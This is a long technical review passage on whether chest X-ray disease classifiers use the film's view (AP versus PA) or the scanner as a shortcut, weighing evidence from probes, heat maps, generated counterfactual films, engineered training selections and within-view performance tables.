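A pooled AUC alone is not evidence of a shortcut, since an AUC of 0.79 could come from a classifier that uses view or from a better one that ignores it. Comparing the pooled AUC with the AUC within each view is more informative. If disease-free films had the same distribution of scores in both views, the pooled AUC would be a weighted average of the two within-view AUCs and could not exceed both. The same would be true if diseased films had the same distribution of scores in both views. A pooled AUC above both within-view AUCs therefore means that scores depend on view among both diseased and disease-free films.

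*CLARiTy* (2025) describes a classifier trained on the NIH collection and reports a higher AUC on all test films (0.825) than on PA films (0.822) or AP films (0.803) alone. This is weak evidence that the classifier uses the view as a shortcut, because the pooled AUC is only 0.003 above the PA figure and all three figures are averages over many labels. The pooled average can exceed both within-view averages even if no single label's pooled AUC exceeds both of its within-view AUCs.

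Scores can also depend on view for legitimate reasons. A bedside patient without pneumonia may well have fluid or a partly collapsed lung that looks like pneumonia. This would raise the scores of pneumonia-free AP films even if the classifier used only the lung regions of the image.

Within-view AUC removes any advantage from the view itself, but it cannot show whether the classifier uses view, because adding the same bonus to every film of one view leaves it unchanged. Kallus and Zhou found a similar limitation with a score for predicting violent reoffending. Its AUC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a white defendant who did, the score correctly ranked the Black defendant as safer in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% when the races were reversed. For chest films, comparing the AUCs for the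 two kinds of mixed pair would reveal a bonus in the same way. Other shortcuts can also inflate within-view AUC. Among AP films, for example, a classifier could use breathing tubes to separate intensive care patients from people in wheelchairs.

Another approach is to weight the test films so that the disease is equally common in both views. Wang and colleagues did this for medical history, weighting each film by the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency expected from the patient's history. If the films in the invented collection were weighted by view in the same way, each diseased AP film would count as 0.625 of a film and each diseased PA film as 2.5. The pooled AUC would drop from 0.79 to 0.725, while the AUC of a classifier that ignored the view would stay at 0.75.

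For medical history, Wang and colleagues found that weighting lowered the AUC, and that pairing diseased and disease-free films from patients with similar predicted risk lowered it further. They caution that this doesn't prove the classifier was inferring the history, because diseased and disease-free films may be harder to tell apart in high-risk patients. The same problem arises with bedside films, where the two may also be harder to tell apart.

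An external test exposes a view shortcut only if the link between view and disease differs at the new hospital. In the invented example, the pooled AUC fell because the prevalences swapped, but at a hospital with the original prevalences it would have stayed at 0.79. Zech and colleagues similarly note that a classifier that treats portable films as a sign of pneumonia may perform well at many hospitals, because filming the sickest patients in bed is so widespread.

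## What trained networks reveal about view and scanner

A network can exploit a difference in disease prevalence between AP and PA films only if it can tell the two views apart. Several teams have shown that networks can distinguish them almost perfectly. It is harder to show that a network trained to find disease uses the view when it scores a film, and most of the published evidence does not show this.

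### Telling AP films from PA films

Janizek and colleagues trained a network on CheXpert to predict view instead of disease, and it reached an AUC of 1.0 on films held back from training. A network of the same design predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.9997.

Networks can separate the views even without training on chest films. The same team took a network trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and passed 10,000 chest films through it. For each film the network produced 1,024 numbers, called features, which a final layer would normally use to calculate the answer. When the researchers plotted the films along the directions in which the features varied most, AP and PA films fell in different parts of the plot.

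Networks can also tell AP from PA films without the printed words. Hosch and colleagues blacked out the digital markers, trained networks on 26,684 films from a Radiological Society of North America competition, and tested them on the films from Essen. The averaged output of five networks reached an AUC above 0.99, even with films shrunk to 128 pixels a side, and it agreed with the human reader slightly more often than the hospital's electronic labels did. Single networks were 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate on the German films than on the American ones, and they misjudged AP films more often than PA films. The blacking out covered only pixels at maximum brightness, so some of the metal letters that radiographers place beside the patient may have stayed visible.

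In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (2025), Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues trained a network on CheXpert and the Spanish PadChest collection and tested it on 87,510 films from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The network correctly sorted 98.5% of them into AP, PA and side views. It occasionally mistook PA films with a large heart for AP films, and AP films with a small heart for PA films. Heart size is therefore both a clue to the view and a sign of disease, so a network that discarded every clue to the view would lose some of its ability to recognise heart disease.

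### Two scanners at Mount Sinai

Networks can also recognise the machine. Zech and colleagues, whose network could tell films from different hospitals apart, trained another to identify which department within Mount Sinai Hospital a portable film came from. They used about 31,000 films, 93% from inpatient wards and the rest from the emergency department. The network correctly classified all 5,805 inpatient test films and all 449 emergency ones.

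The researchers found the explanation only when they went through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm films with the grey scale inverted, so that air looked white, and these films carried distinctive text giving the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. Anyone who compared a film from each manufacturer would have noticed the differences, but nobody had done so before training.

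Pneumonia was labeled on 41.1% of the inpatient films and 32.8% of the emergency films, so the department was a possible but poor shortcut. There were so few emergency films that ranking all the films by department alone would give an AUC for pneumonia of only about 0.51. A network could therefore recognize the scanner perfectly and gain almost nothing from it. The gain would be larger at a hospital that kept one machine for intensive care and another for outpatients, the case that Zech and colleagues worry about.

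All of these films were portable, so the experiment is about scanners and departments and provides little evidence about AP versus PA views. The researchers did not test whether their pneumonia network used the department or favoured portable films.

Inverted films are an extreme case, but less obvious traces of the scanner seem to be common. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, studied foundation models, large networks trained once and then reused as a source of features for many tasks. A simple linear classifier, using the features of 20,000 chest films taken at 79 American sites, identified which of 15 manufacturers had made the scanner for 86% of films. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been right for 32%.

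### View in the features of disease networks

A network trained only on disease labels is not directly trained to record the view. To test whether it does so anyway, researchers use a probe, a small extra model trained to predict a property such as view from the network's features without changing them.

Pereira and colleagues trained a network on the 14 NIH disease labels, with a probe attached to predict view from the network's features. During training, they kept the probe's errors from adjusting the layers that produce the features, so only the disease labels shaped those layers. The probe predicted view with an AUC of 0.993. The AUCs for the 14 disease labels were all lower, with emphysema the highest at 0.93 and pneumonia at 0.77. Part of this gap must come from errors in the disease labels, which are less reliable than the records of view.

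Pereira and colleagues conclude that the network is at high risk of using view as a shortcut. Their result is weaker evidence than it seems, because their network was pretrained on ImageNet, and Janizek and colleagues found that such a network separates the views before any training on disease labels. Disease training may have left that information in place. A fairer test would apply the same probe before and after disease training and compare the results.

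Information in the features also may not affect the disease score, because the score is a weighted sum of the features and the weights can cancel out the differences between AP and PA films. Janizek and colleagues roughly checked this in their CheXpert network. They reduced its features to the two directions of greatest variation, fitted one simple model for view and another for the presence of any disease, and compared the two models' weights. The correlation was 0.20, where 0 would mean the weights were unrelated. This suggests a modest overlap between view and disease, although two directions leave out much of the information that 1,024 features can hold.

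A probe on the last layer also doesn't show which clue the network picked up. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes earlier experiments with probes at successive depths of networks trained on images with artificial shortcuts. Uniform noise across the whole image became detectable in the early layers, and a small red square in the later ones. View leaves both image-wide and local traces, such as scatter over the whole film and a printed word in the corner, so a network might pick it up at several depths.

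### Agreement between public models

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested whether different models treat the same films as similar. For each film, they found the ten films with the most similar features according to one model, did the same with another model, and counted the overlap. Across 18 public models and 2,500 chest films from six collections, two models shared an average of 9% of these similar films. The overlap between a public model and an untrained network was 4%.

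The overlap varied from film to film, and the researchers calculated how much of the variation they could predict from facts about the film.

| Known about the film | Variation explained by this alone | Added when the other three are known |
|---|---|---|
| Collection it came from | 48% | 13.8% |
| View | 36% | 1.7% |
| Sex and age | 15% | 1.4% |
| The 14 findings | 10% | 0.7% |

Agreement between models therefore depends more on the collection and the view than on disease. But most of the 36% for view overlaps with the other facts, probably mainly the collection, because some hospitals supply mostly AP films and others mostly PA films. If the analysis treated "not recorded" as a value of its own, much of the 36% could also come from 109 films in two Vietnamese collections that do not record view. One of these collections consists of children's films, on which the models shared 33% of neighbours,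 compared with 7% on AP films and 10% on PA films.

The study is good evidence that where and how a film was made strongly influences how models represent it. It is only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because two models can disagree about which films are similar and still give those films sound disease scores.

### Predicting view from the pneumonia score

In the most informative test, Janizek and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on CheXpert, then trained a second, much smaller network to predict the view from the first network's pneumonia score alone, a single number per film. If AP and PA films had the same distribution of scores, the small network could do no better than chance.

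A small network trained to guess the view from the pneumonia network's scores reached an AUC of 0.76, but one trained to guess the patient's sex from the same scores did no better than chance. Yet a network can identify sex from a film almost as well as view. Sex was useless for predicting the label, since 2.39% of films from men and 2.42% of films from women had a pneumonia label, whereas the label was nearly twice as common on PA films as on AP films. The pneumonia network's score evidently did not depend on everything the network could detect.

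An AUC above 0.5 in this test does not by itself prove a shortcut. If more of the patients filmed standing really have pneumonia, even a flawless classifier will give PA films higher scores on average. It is possible to work out how large this effect can be. If scores depended on pneumonia and nothing else,

AUC for guessing view = 0.5 + (prevalence on PA films − prevalence on AP films) × (AUC for pneumonia − 0.5).

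With prevalences of 3.9% and 2.1%, a classifier that detected pneumonia perfectly would give a result of 0.509. To reach 0.76, the true prevalences would have to differ by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers repeated the test with classifiers trained on artificial selections from CheXpert. Each selection had 10,000 films of each view and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, but the split of pneumonia films between the views varied from one selection to another. The last column below shows the formula's result for a perfect classifier, assuming the test films had the same prevalences as the training films.

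| Training films | Pneumonia on AP films | Pneumonia on PA films | AUC for guessing view | Highest AUC that pneumonia alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced selection | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full CheXpert | 2.1% | 3.9% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 10-to-1 selection | 0.9% | 9.1% | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 100-to-1 selection | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Differences in pneumonia between the two groups of patients are far too small to explain these results. Differences in other conditions that look like pneumonia on a film, such as fluid and collapsed lung, are a more plausible explanation.

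The balanced selection counts against the simplest form of this explanation. Choosing films so that pneumonia was equally common in both views would not have made the bedside patients healthier in other respects, yet the view could no longer be inferred from the scores. If fluid and collapsed lung had been raising or lowering the AP scores by themselves, some difference should have remained.

Other illnesses could still matter indirectly. In the unbalanced selections, anything typical of bedside patients, including edema or a breathing tube, becomes a sign that the pneumonia label is unlikely. A classifier could learn to rely on the edema and the tubes without using the shoulder blades or the heart shadow. The test cannot distinguish a score that depends on the view from one that depends on other things typical of bedside patients.

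An AUC of 0.50 doesn't prove that a classifier ignores view. Suppose fluid would otherwise raise the scores of AP films. A network trained on balanced data could detect the view and lower those scores by the same amount. The score distributions for AP and PA films would then match because the network used the view.

The small network's AUC also doesn't show which view had the higher scores. In CheXpert, the shortcut would give PA films higher scores. The experiment therefore supports the more general claim that networks learn whatever association between view and label is present in their training films. Janizek and colleagues then used the small network as an opponent during training to remove information about view from the score.

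### Heat maps

Heat maps colour each part of a film by how much it contributed to a network's output, and they seem to show shortcuts directly. The best-known examples for portable films are in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* (Zech, 2018), a blog post about a network trained on the NIH collection. The maps divide each film into a 7 by 7 grid. For each region, Zech calculated the probability of disease the network would assign from that region alone and compared it with the prevalence in the whole collection.

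On a portable film of a patient with an enlarged heart, the map had high values over the heart, but also over the printed word "PORTABLE", the letter marking the patient's left side and the edges of the image. On a second patient's film, taken with a fixed machine, the heart again raised the score, but the area around the side marker lowered it.

The pneumonia examples are more worrying. The network gave one film a 5% probability of pneumonia, placing it at the 97.5th percentile of a collection where the average was 1.2%. The lower edges of the picture contributed most to this score, while two of the most suspicious areas in the right lung reduced it. On another film, at the 88th percentile, a suspicious patch in the upper right lung also lowered the score, while the word "PORTABLE" and the side markers raised it. Zech suspects that the network relies on such features more for pneumonia than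 for an enlarged heart because the signs of pneumonia are harder to find.

These are a few chosen films, with no count of how often the pattern occurs. The NIH files do not record which films are portable, so Zech could not check how strongly the word is associated with disease. The regions are also less separate than the grid implies, because each one draws on the picture around it. A high value at the word "PORTABLE" gives good reason to suspect that the network uses it, but erasing the word and scoring the film again would be a better test. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a test closer to this for another shortcut, the drains that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Performance at detecting pneumothorax fell when the researchers excluded the films with drains.

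A heat map without suspicious spots is even harder to interpret. Janizek and colleagues mapped their view classifier with Expected Gradients, a method that gradually changes a reference film into the one being explained, adds up how much each pixel changes the output along the way, and averages the results over many reference films. The side marker and printed text helped the classifier recognise view, but so did pixels all over the image, including inside the lungs. Zech and colleagues found much the same for a network that identified hospitals. In 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

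The lungs themselves carry information about the view, so a pneumonia classifier could be using it even if its heat maps highlight only the lungs. Janizek and colleagues conclude that heat maps can help reveal questionable behaviour but can hardly rule it out. For the same reason, covering the word "PORTABLE" would remove only one of many clues, as the Essen results with blacked-out markers confirm.

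### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest films, often with positive and negative films from different sources. For example, *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) compares 655 films of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 pre-pandemic films of other pneumonias. It also summarises how DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and image-generating networks to examine what COVID-19 classifiers had learned. The classifiers relied on regions outside the lungs for most films, and on shortcuts instead of signs of the disease.

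*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* lists the patient's position among the known shortcuts in COVID-19 detection. Position and printed markers are both plausible clues outside the lungs. But when the positive and negative films come from different hospitals or years, the posture, markers, scanner and image processing can all change together. A classifier that relies on regions outside the lungs has then learned something other than the disease, but this reliance doesn't show how much of what it learned is the view.

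## Experiments that change the link between view and disease

A more direct test for a shortcut is to train the classifier on films chosen so that a disease is linked to one view, then test it on films without that link. If its errors follow the link in the training films, it must have learned some difference between AP and PA films other than the disease.

### A perfect link

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, selected 433 films from PadChest, the Spanish collection, so that every training film with cardiomegaly was AP and every normal one was PA. They altered no pixels or labels. They trained a network on 275 of these films, and it correctly classified 47 of 48 validation films (97.9%) with the same link between view and diagnosis. The test set also included normal AP films and PA films with cardiomegaly, which were absent from training.

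| Test films | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, AP | 29 | 100% |
| Normal, PA | 28 | 96% |
| Cardiomegaly, PA | 25 | 40% |
| Normal, AP | 28 | 39% |

The network correctly classified 21 of the 53 films that broke the link between view and disease, or 40% (95% interval roughly 28% to 53%). A network that relied on view alone would have got nearly all of them wrong, so this one still used the heart to some extent.

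Magnification could cause some of the errors even if the network never recognised the view. A network that measured only heart size would classify some normal AP films as enlarged, because the heart looks bigger on them, but it should then do well on PA films of enlarged hearts. As long as those enlarged hearts still tend to look bigger than normal hearts on AP films, the network's accuracies on the two groups should add up to at least 100% at any cut-off. They add up to 79%, which suggests that the network used other signs of the view, although with so few films the shortfall could be due to chance.

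Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a comparison network trained on equally few films without the link between view and disease. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) makes that comparison for patient characteristics such as sex, but not for view. Sex is the closest parallel, because networks recognise it almost as well as view. When sex and diagnosis always coincided in training, the AUC for heart failure on test films without that link was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on a similar number of films without the link. For pneumonia, the AUC was 0.63 instead of 0.82 in CheXpert, and 0.53 instead of 0.78 in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection released by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

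A perfect link between view and disease is an extreme case, because view then predicts the training labels as well as heart size does, and training does not penalize the network for relying on view. Jabbour and colleagues found that even marital status, which a network could barely infer from a film (AUC 0.65), reduced accuracy when it coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. In an ordinary collection, a network that relied on view alone would make many mistakes in training. In the NIH collection, for example, view alone predicts cardiomegaly with an AUC of only 0.52. Zhang and colleagues present their experiment as an illustration and point out that the perfect link does not exist in PadChest as a whole.

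### Widening the gap in pneumonia

Janizek and colleagues varied the strength of the link between view and disease. They took the classifiers trained on the artificial CheXpert selections described earlier and tested them on MIMIC-CXR.

| Pneumonia on PA films relative to AP films | AP films with pneumonia in training | AUC on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 500 | 0.651 |
| 2 to 1 | about 333 | 0.624 |
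| 10 to 1 | about 91 | 0.585 |
| 100 to 1 | 10 | 0.575 |

External performance fell as the prevalence gap grew, mostly by 10 to 1. The first drop in AUC, 0.027 between equal prevalence and 2 to 1, is the least certain. Janizek and colleagues give only one figure for each selection. When they trained a classifier three times on the full CheXpert collection, its AUC on MIMIC-CXR had a standard deviation of 0.016. If results from the smaller selections vary at least as much, the first drop could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the total drop of 0.076.

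The classifiers may also have had too few examples of pneumonia on bedside films. With only 10 to learn from, a classifier could miss pneumonia on AP films because it looks different there. Testing within each view would help distinguish this from a shortcut, but the MIMIC-CXR files did not record view at the time. The researchers therefore also could not check which view had more pneumonia at the new hospital.

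The amount of training data also mattered. The classifier trained on all of CheXpert, with its natural link between pneumonia and PA films, reached an average AUC of 0.703 on MIMIC-CXR. The classifier trained on the balanced selection, which had about a tenth as many films, reached 0.651.

### Giving the same patient the other view

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) generated counterfactuals, which are pictures of how a patient's film might have looked if one thing had been different. They changed the view and kept the patient the same. If switching only the view changes a classifier's answer, the classifier depends on view.

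Their generator first compresses a film into a smaller set of numbers. A second network learns the path between these numbers and random noise. In training it receives mixtures of the two,

mixture = (1 − *t*) × compressed film + *t* × noise,

where *t* runs from 0 (all film) to 1 (all noise). It also receives the view and the patient's sex, age and effusion status, and learns to predict the direction from film to noise.

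To turn an AP film into a PA film, the generator follows these directions from the film to noise in 200 small steps, using the patient's true details. This noise should contain whatever those details do not explain, such as the shape of the patient's ribs. The generator then runs the steps in reverse with the view set to PA and the other details unchanged, and expands the result into a picture.

Xing and colleagues built ten training sets of about 5,000 to 6,000 NIH films each, in which effusion was more common on PA films than on AP films. Even the set with the weakest link between view and effusion was unbalanced, with effusion on 9.9% of AP films and 17.9% of PA films. In the set with the strongest link, the figures were 0.6% and 81.0%. They trained effusion classifiers on each set, then switched the view of every test film. The share of films for which the classifier's answer changed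 rose from 11% at the weakest link to 47% at the strongest. Mirroring the films, shifting them slightly or changing their contrast produced no such rise.

The AUC on real films ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 across the ten levels. Xing and colleagues conclude that standard accuracy measures miss the shortcut, but this is doubtful. If the test films had shared the strongest training link between view and disease, view alone would have given an AUC of 0.96, by the formula for a yes-or-no score. A classifier that relied heavily on view should then have scored well above 0.84. The link was probably weaker in the test films, in which case the drop in AUC was itself a sign of the shortcut.

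### How a generated film can mislead

According to a separate classifier, the generator switched the view in 99.6% of films, but the effusion classifiers' output matched the original effusion status in only 73% of them. Some of the mismatches are classifier errors, because the match rate was only 81% to 83% even when the generator changed just age or sex. The remaining gap of 8 to 10 percentage points suggests that switching the view sometimes adds or removes signs of fluid, in which case a good effusion classifier should change its output.

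The generator can also alter signs of severity when it changes the view. It was trained on real AP films without any record of the patients' posture, tubes or overall illness, so an "AP version" of a healthy outpatient's film could acquire other features of a bedside patient. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes there are no such unrecorded influences, and that real data probably violate this assumption.

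The results on BRAX, a Brazilian collection, suggest that the problem is real. For these films, the generator also received a label for support devices and was supposed to leave the devices unchanged when it switched the view. A device classifier found the original device status in 67% of films after the generator switched the view, compared with 79% after it changed the effusion. The generator had no device label for the NIH films.

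These flaws alone do not explain why the share of changed answers rose from 11% to 47%, since the researchers used the same generator at every level. But they make the 11% hard to interpret. They also make it unclear whether the classifiers at the strongest link relied on the view's geometry or on tubes and other things that changed with it.

### Training on generated films

Xing and colleagues then added view-switched films to the training data, so that each patient appeared in both views with the same effusion label. They compared this with duplicating real films from the rarer combinations of view and effusion, and with ordinary alterations such as cropping and rotation. All three training sets were the same size. The table gives the share of answers that changed when the view of a test film was switched.

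| Effusion in training (AP / PA films) | No remedy | Duplicated films | Ordinary alterations | Generated films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 17.9% | 7.0% | 21.4% | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| 3.8% / 39.7% | 25.3% | 30.7% | 26.3% | 10.1% |
| 0.6% / 81.0% | 59.3% | 46.8% | 65.5% | 11.5% |

Only the generated films kept the share low at every level. The 59.3% without a remedy comes from a different experiment than the 47% above. It varied between test groups with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, but the reduction to 11.5% is too large to attribute to this variation.

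One weakness of the measure is that it counts an answer as changed only if the score crosses 0.5. When effusion is rare, most scores are far below 0.5, so a classifier can score one view higher without changing many answers. This may be why duplicating films appeared to make the results worse when the link between view and disease was weakest. Duplication made effusion more common in training and probably moved more scores close to 0.5.

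Training with generated films hardly improved performance on real films. At the strongest link, the AUC was 0.712 with generated films and 0.703 without a remedy, both far below the 0.852 reached with generated films at the weakest link. Posture may be part of the reason, since a generated AP film made from a standing patient's film may leave the fluid where it was instead of spreading it out behind the lung. The training set with the strongest link had only 31 real AP films with effusion from which a classifier could learn the difference.

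The researchers made the training films with one version of the generator and tested the result with another, so that the test would not reward classifiers for agreeing with a single generator. The two versions are closely related, though, and may make similar mistakes. Comparing the scores for real AP and PA films would be a useful further check.

Training on real counterexamples did restore accuracy in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with everyday photographs. They trained a network on pictures in which a small patch always marked cars, then continued training with patched pictures of other objects and unpatched pictures of cars. The share of answers that the patch could change fell from 34% to 10%, and accuracy on cars rose from 48% to 81%. A removable patch is a much simpler problem than view, which affects the whole film.

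### Engineered and natural links

Odds ratios put all these links on one scale. Each ratio below compares the odds of disease in the view where it is more common with the odds in the other view, and is calculated from the published counts and prevalences.

| Films and disease | Origin of the link | View with more disease | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, cardiomegaly | Natural | AP | 1.2 |
| NIH, effusion | Natural | AP | 1.6 |
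| NIH, pneumonia | Natural | AP | 1.9 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | Natural | PA | 1.9 |
| Xing and colleagues, weakest | Engineered | PA | 2.0 |
| Janizek and colleagues, 2 to 1 | Engineered | PA | 2.1 |
| NIH, consolidation | Natural | AP | 3.3 |
| Janizek and colleagues, 10 to 1 | Engineered | PA | 11 |
| NIH, edema | Natural | AP | 12 |
| Xing and colleagues, middle | Engineered | PA | 17 |
| Janizek and colleagues, 100 to 1 | Engineered | PA | 110 |
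| Xing and colleagues, strongest | Engineered | PA | 690 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Engineered | AP | Unlimited |

The largest effects come from experiments with links far stronger than any natural one listed here. The natural links for pneumonia and effusion are about as strong as the weakest engineered ones, for which the evidence of harm is weak. External AUC may have fallen by 0.027, and answers changed in 7% to 11% of films, though errors by the generator could explain those changes. A link of this size can still affect the scores, since Janizek and colleagues could guess the view from the pneumonia scores of a classifier trained on the full CheXpert collection.

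Edema is a stronger candidate. Its natural link to the view is about as strong as the link created by the 10-to-1 selection, which lowered external AUC by 0.066, and somewhat weaker than the middle level, at which a quarter of answers changed. However, none of these experiments trained a classifier on edema with its natural link. Edema may also be easier to see than pneumonia, in which case a classifier would benefit less from using the view.

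Small training sets probably exaggerate the effects. A network trained on a few hundred diseased films has less chance to learn the real signs of disease than one trained on a full collection, so it may depend more on an easy clue such as the view.

Both graded experiments tied disease to PA films, the reverse of the usual pattern. This helps rule out the poorer general health of bedside patients as an explanation, since it would not normally raise the scores of standing patients. But in most hospitals, view, tubes and severity are all associated with disease, so a classifier trained there could still use the others if the view were removed as a clue.

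### Breaking natural links in the test set

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, left the natural links in the training films and removed them only from the test films. They trained a network to find fractures on hip films from Mount Sinai. They then matched each of 207 test films with a fracture to a fracture-free film from a similar patient, and repeated this using more and more characteristics for the match.

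| Characteristics matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also hospital details such as scanner, department and priority | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network did no better than chance. The hospital details alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

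This network was unusually weak. The researchers shrank each film to 299 pixels a side and reduced it to ten numbers, most of which mainly reflected the scanner, so a thin fracture line could easily be lost. Only 572 of the training films showed a fracture. When the team ran the same kind of test on a hip network that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, the AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That network first located the hip joint and then processed it at much higher resolution. The Adelaide records also contained fewer characteristics to match, so the test was less demanding.

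The fall to chance therefore does not carry over to chest classifiers, which researchers usually train more fully and on many more diseased films. The hip films were also all AP or "frog-leg" views, so the experiment did not compare AP with PA. The method does carry over, as does the warning that matching on age and sex may reveal almost nothing. Someone using the public NIH files could also match on view, but not on scanner, department or severity.

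Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who combines the network's score with known patient details as if the two were independent evidence. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap. The loss was small, but a doctor reading chest films could make the same error and count the patient's condition twice if the classifier raised its score for AP views.

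## Research classifiers measured within each view

Classifiers trained on ordinary collections, where no one has engineered a link between view and disease, also perform differently on AP and PA films, but how much depends heavily on the measure. With the same threshold for both views, one NIH classifier's sensitivity differs between them by more than 30 percentage points for several diseases, while another's average AUC differs by only 0.02.

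### Sensitivity at a shared threshold

Pereira and colleagues set one threshold per disease for their NIH network, at the best point on that disease's ROC curve, and measured sensitivity on AP and PA films separately. They divided the collection into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. The table shows the averages. The last column comes from a calculation explained below.

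| Label | Share of its films that are PA | Sensitivity on PA films | Sensitivity on AP films | AP sensitivity expected from prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | 12% | 52% | 90% | 92% |
| Consolidation | 33% | 53% | 88% | 85% |
| Pneumonia | 44% | 55% | 79% | 77% |
| Infiltration | 47% | 43% | 82% | 72% |
| Effusion | 49% | 83% | 84% | 89% |
| Atelectasis | 50% | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| Cardiomegaly | 56% | 90% | 82% | 91% |
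| Emphysema | 60% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Mass | 62% | 80% | 72% | 79% |
| Pneumothorax | 64% | 83% | 71% | 80% |
| Nodule | 66% | 69% | 66% | 59% |
| Pleural thickening | 71% | 80% | 66% | 66% |
| Fibrosis | 84% | 77% | 45% | 42% |
| Hernia | 85% | 82% | 55% | 57% |

The hernia figure for AP films is the least certain. The whole collection has only about 33 AP films with a hernia, and the sensitivity had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across the five runs.

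Pereira and colleagues conclude that the network does better on the view it saw most often in training. They evidently mean the view that supplies most of the films with the disease in question, since PA films make up 60% of the collection but sensitivity is higher on them for only seven of the 14 diseases. Sensitivity is higher on the view with more films of the disease in every case except emphysema, where the difference is small enough to be chance.

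It explains the size of the gap much less well. Infiltration and effusion both have roughly equal numbers of AP and PA films, yet sensitivity differs between the views by 39 points for infiltration, the largest gap of all, and by about 1 point for effusion. The network also had plenty of examples to learn from, since more than 9,000 PA films have an infiltration label.

### Shifted scores fit the pattern better

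The network may also have learned how common each disease is in each view and shifted its scores to match. It would then score AP films higher for edema and lower for hernia. It cannot be adding the same amount for every disease, because sensitivity would then be higher on AP films for all of them.

A short calculation gives the expected size of each shift. Suppose that the network separates diseased from disease-free films equally well in both views, and that the scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Then

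shift = ln(odds ratio) ÷ separation.

The odds ratio compares how common the disease is on AP and PA films. The separation is the distance between the average scores of diseased and disease-free films, and it is calculated from the AUC. Both the shift and the separation are in standard deviations. The AUC of 0.90 for edema gives a separation of 1.85, and the AUC of 0.72 for infiltration gives 0.84.

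When a disease is hard to see, the separation is small and the prior odds have more influence. This explains much of the difference between infiltration and effusion, which have similar odds ratios (1.9 and 1.6) but expected shifts of 0.76 and 0.28 standard deviations.

The last column of the table is the sensitivity on PA films plus the expected shift. It predicts sensitivity on AP films without using any information about it, and is off by less than 5 points on average, compared with 18 points if sensitivity is assumed to be equal in both views. The prediction is closest for some of the diseases most strongly tied to one view, including edema, fibrosis and hernia.

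For cardiomegaly, pneumothorax and mass, the share of cases the network found on AP films was 7 to 9 points lower than the calculation predicts. Cardiomegaly and pneumothorax are plausibly harder to recognise on bedside films, where normal hearts look large and free air rises to the front of the chest. Image quality and posture therefore probably matter too, but less than the shift does for the diseases with the widest gaps.

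The calculation uses the pooled AUC for each disease because Pereira and colleagues did not report AUC by view. A good fit does not prove that the network recognised the view itself, since breathing tubes or other illnesses typical of bedside patients could shift the scores by a similar amount.

Edema may also be easier to see in patients filmed in bed. Specificity by view would help separate the two explanations, but Pereira and colleagues did not report it. If the shift came from prior odds, specificity for edema would be roughly 72% on AP films and 96% on PA films.

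Another way to separate them is to change the training films and keep the test films the same. Glocker and colleagues did this for race and sex by training classifiers on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, then testing each on both collections. The gaps in sensitivity and false-alarm rate were largely the same with either training collection, which suggests that they came from the mix of test patients. The same experiment could test the effect of view on pneumonia classifiers, because the pneumonia label is more common on AP films in the NIH collection and on PA films in CheXpert. If classifiers trained on the two collections had opposite sensitivity gaps on the same test films, the training would have to be the cause.

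### AUC in the NIH test set

The classifier in *CLARiTy* has two versions, one for films shrunk to 512 pixels a side and one for films shrunk to 224. The table gives each version's AUC on the official NIH test set, averaged over the 14 labels.

| Test films | Number | AUC at 512 pixels | AUC at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,595 | 0.825 | 0.808 |
| PA | 11,096 | 0.822 | 0.803 |
| AP | 14,499 | 0.803 | 0.786 |
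| Age under 40 | 8,411 | 0.770 | 0.749 |
| Age 40–59 | 11,222 | 0.821 | 0.805 |
| Age 60–74 | 5,412 | 0.812 | 0.795 |
| Age 75 and over | 550 | 0.814 | 0.798 |

Both versions did slightly worse on AP films. *CLARiTy* calls these subgroup results descriptive, warns that the analysis was not designed to establish differences between groups, and gives no confidence intervals for them. The agreement between the two versions adds little evidence, because the 512-pixel version started training from the finished 224-pixel one.

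If the gap is real, it has several possible causes. AP films are often of poorer quality, and the patients may have several conditions that overlap on the film. The network also trained on fewer AP films than PA films. AP films make up 57% of the official test set but only about 35% of the films set aside for training, a figure calculated by subtracting the test set from the whole collection.

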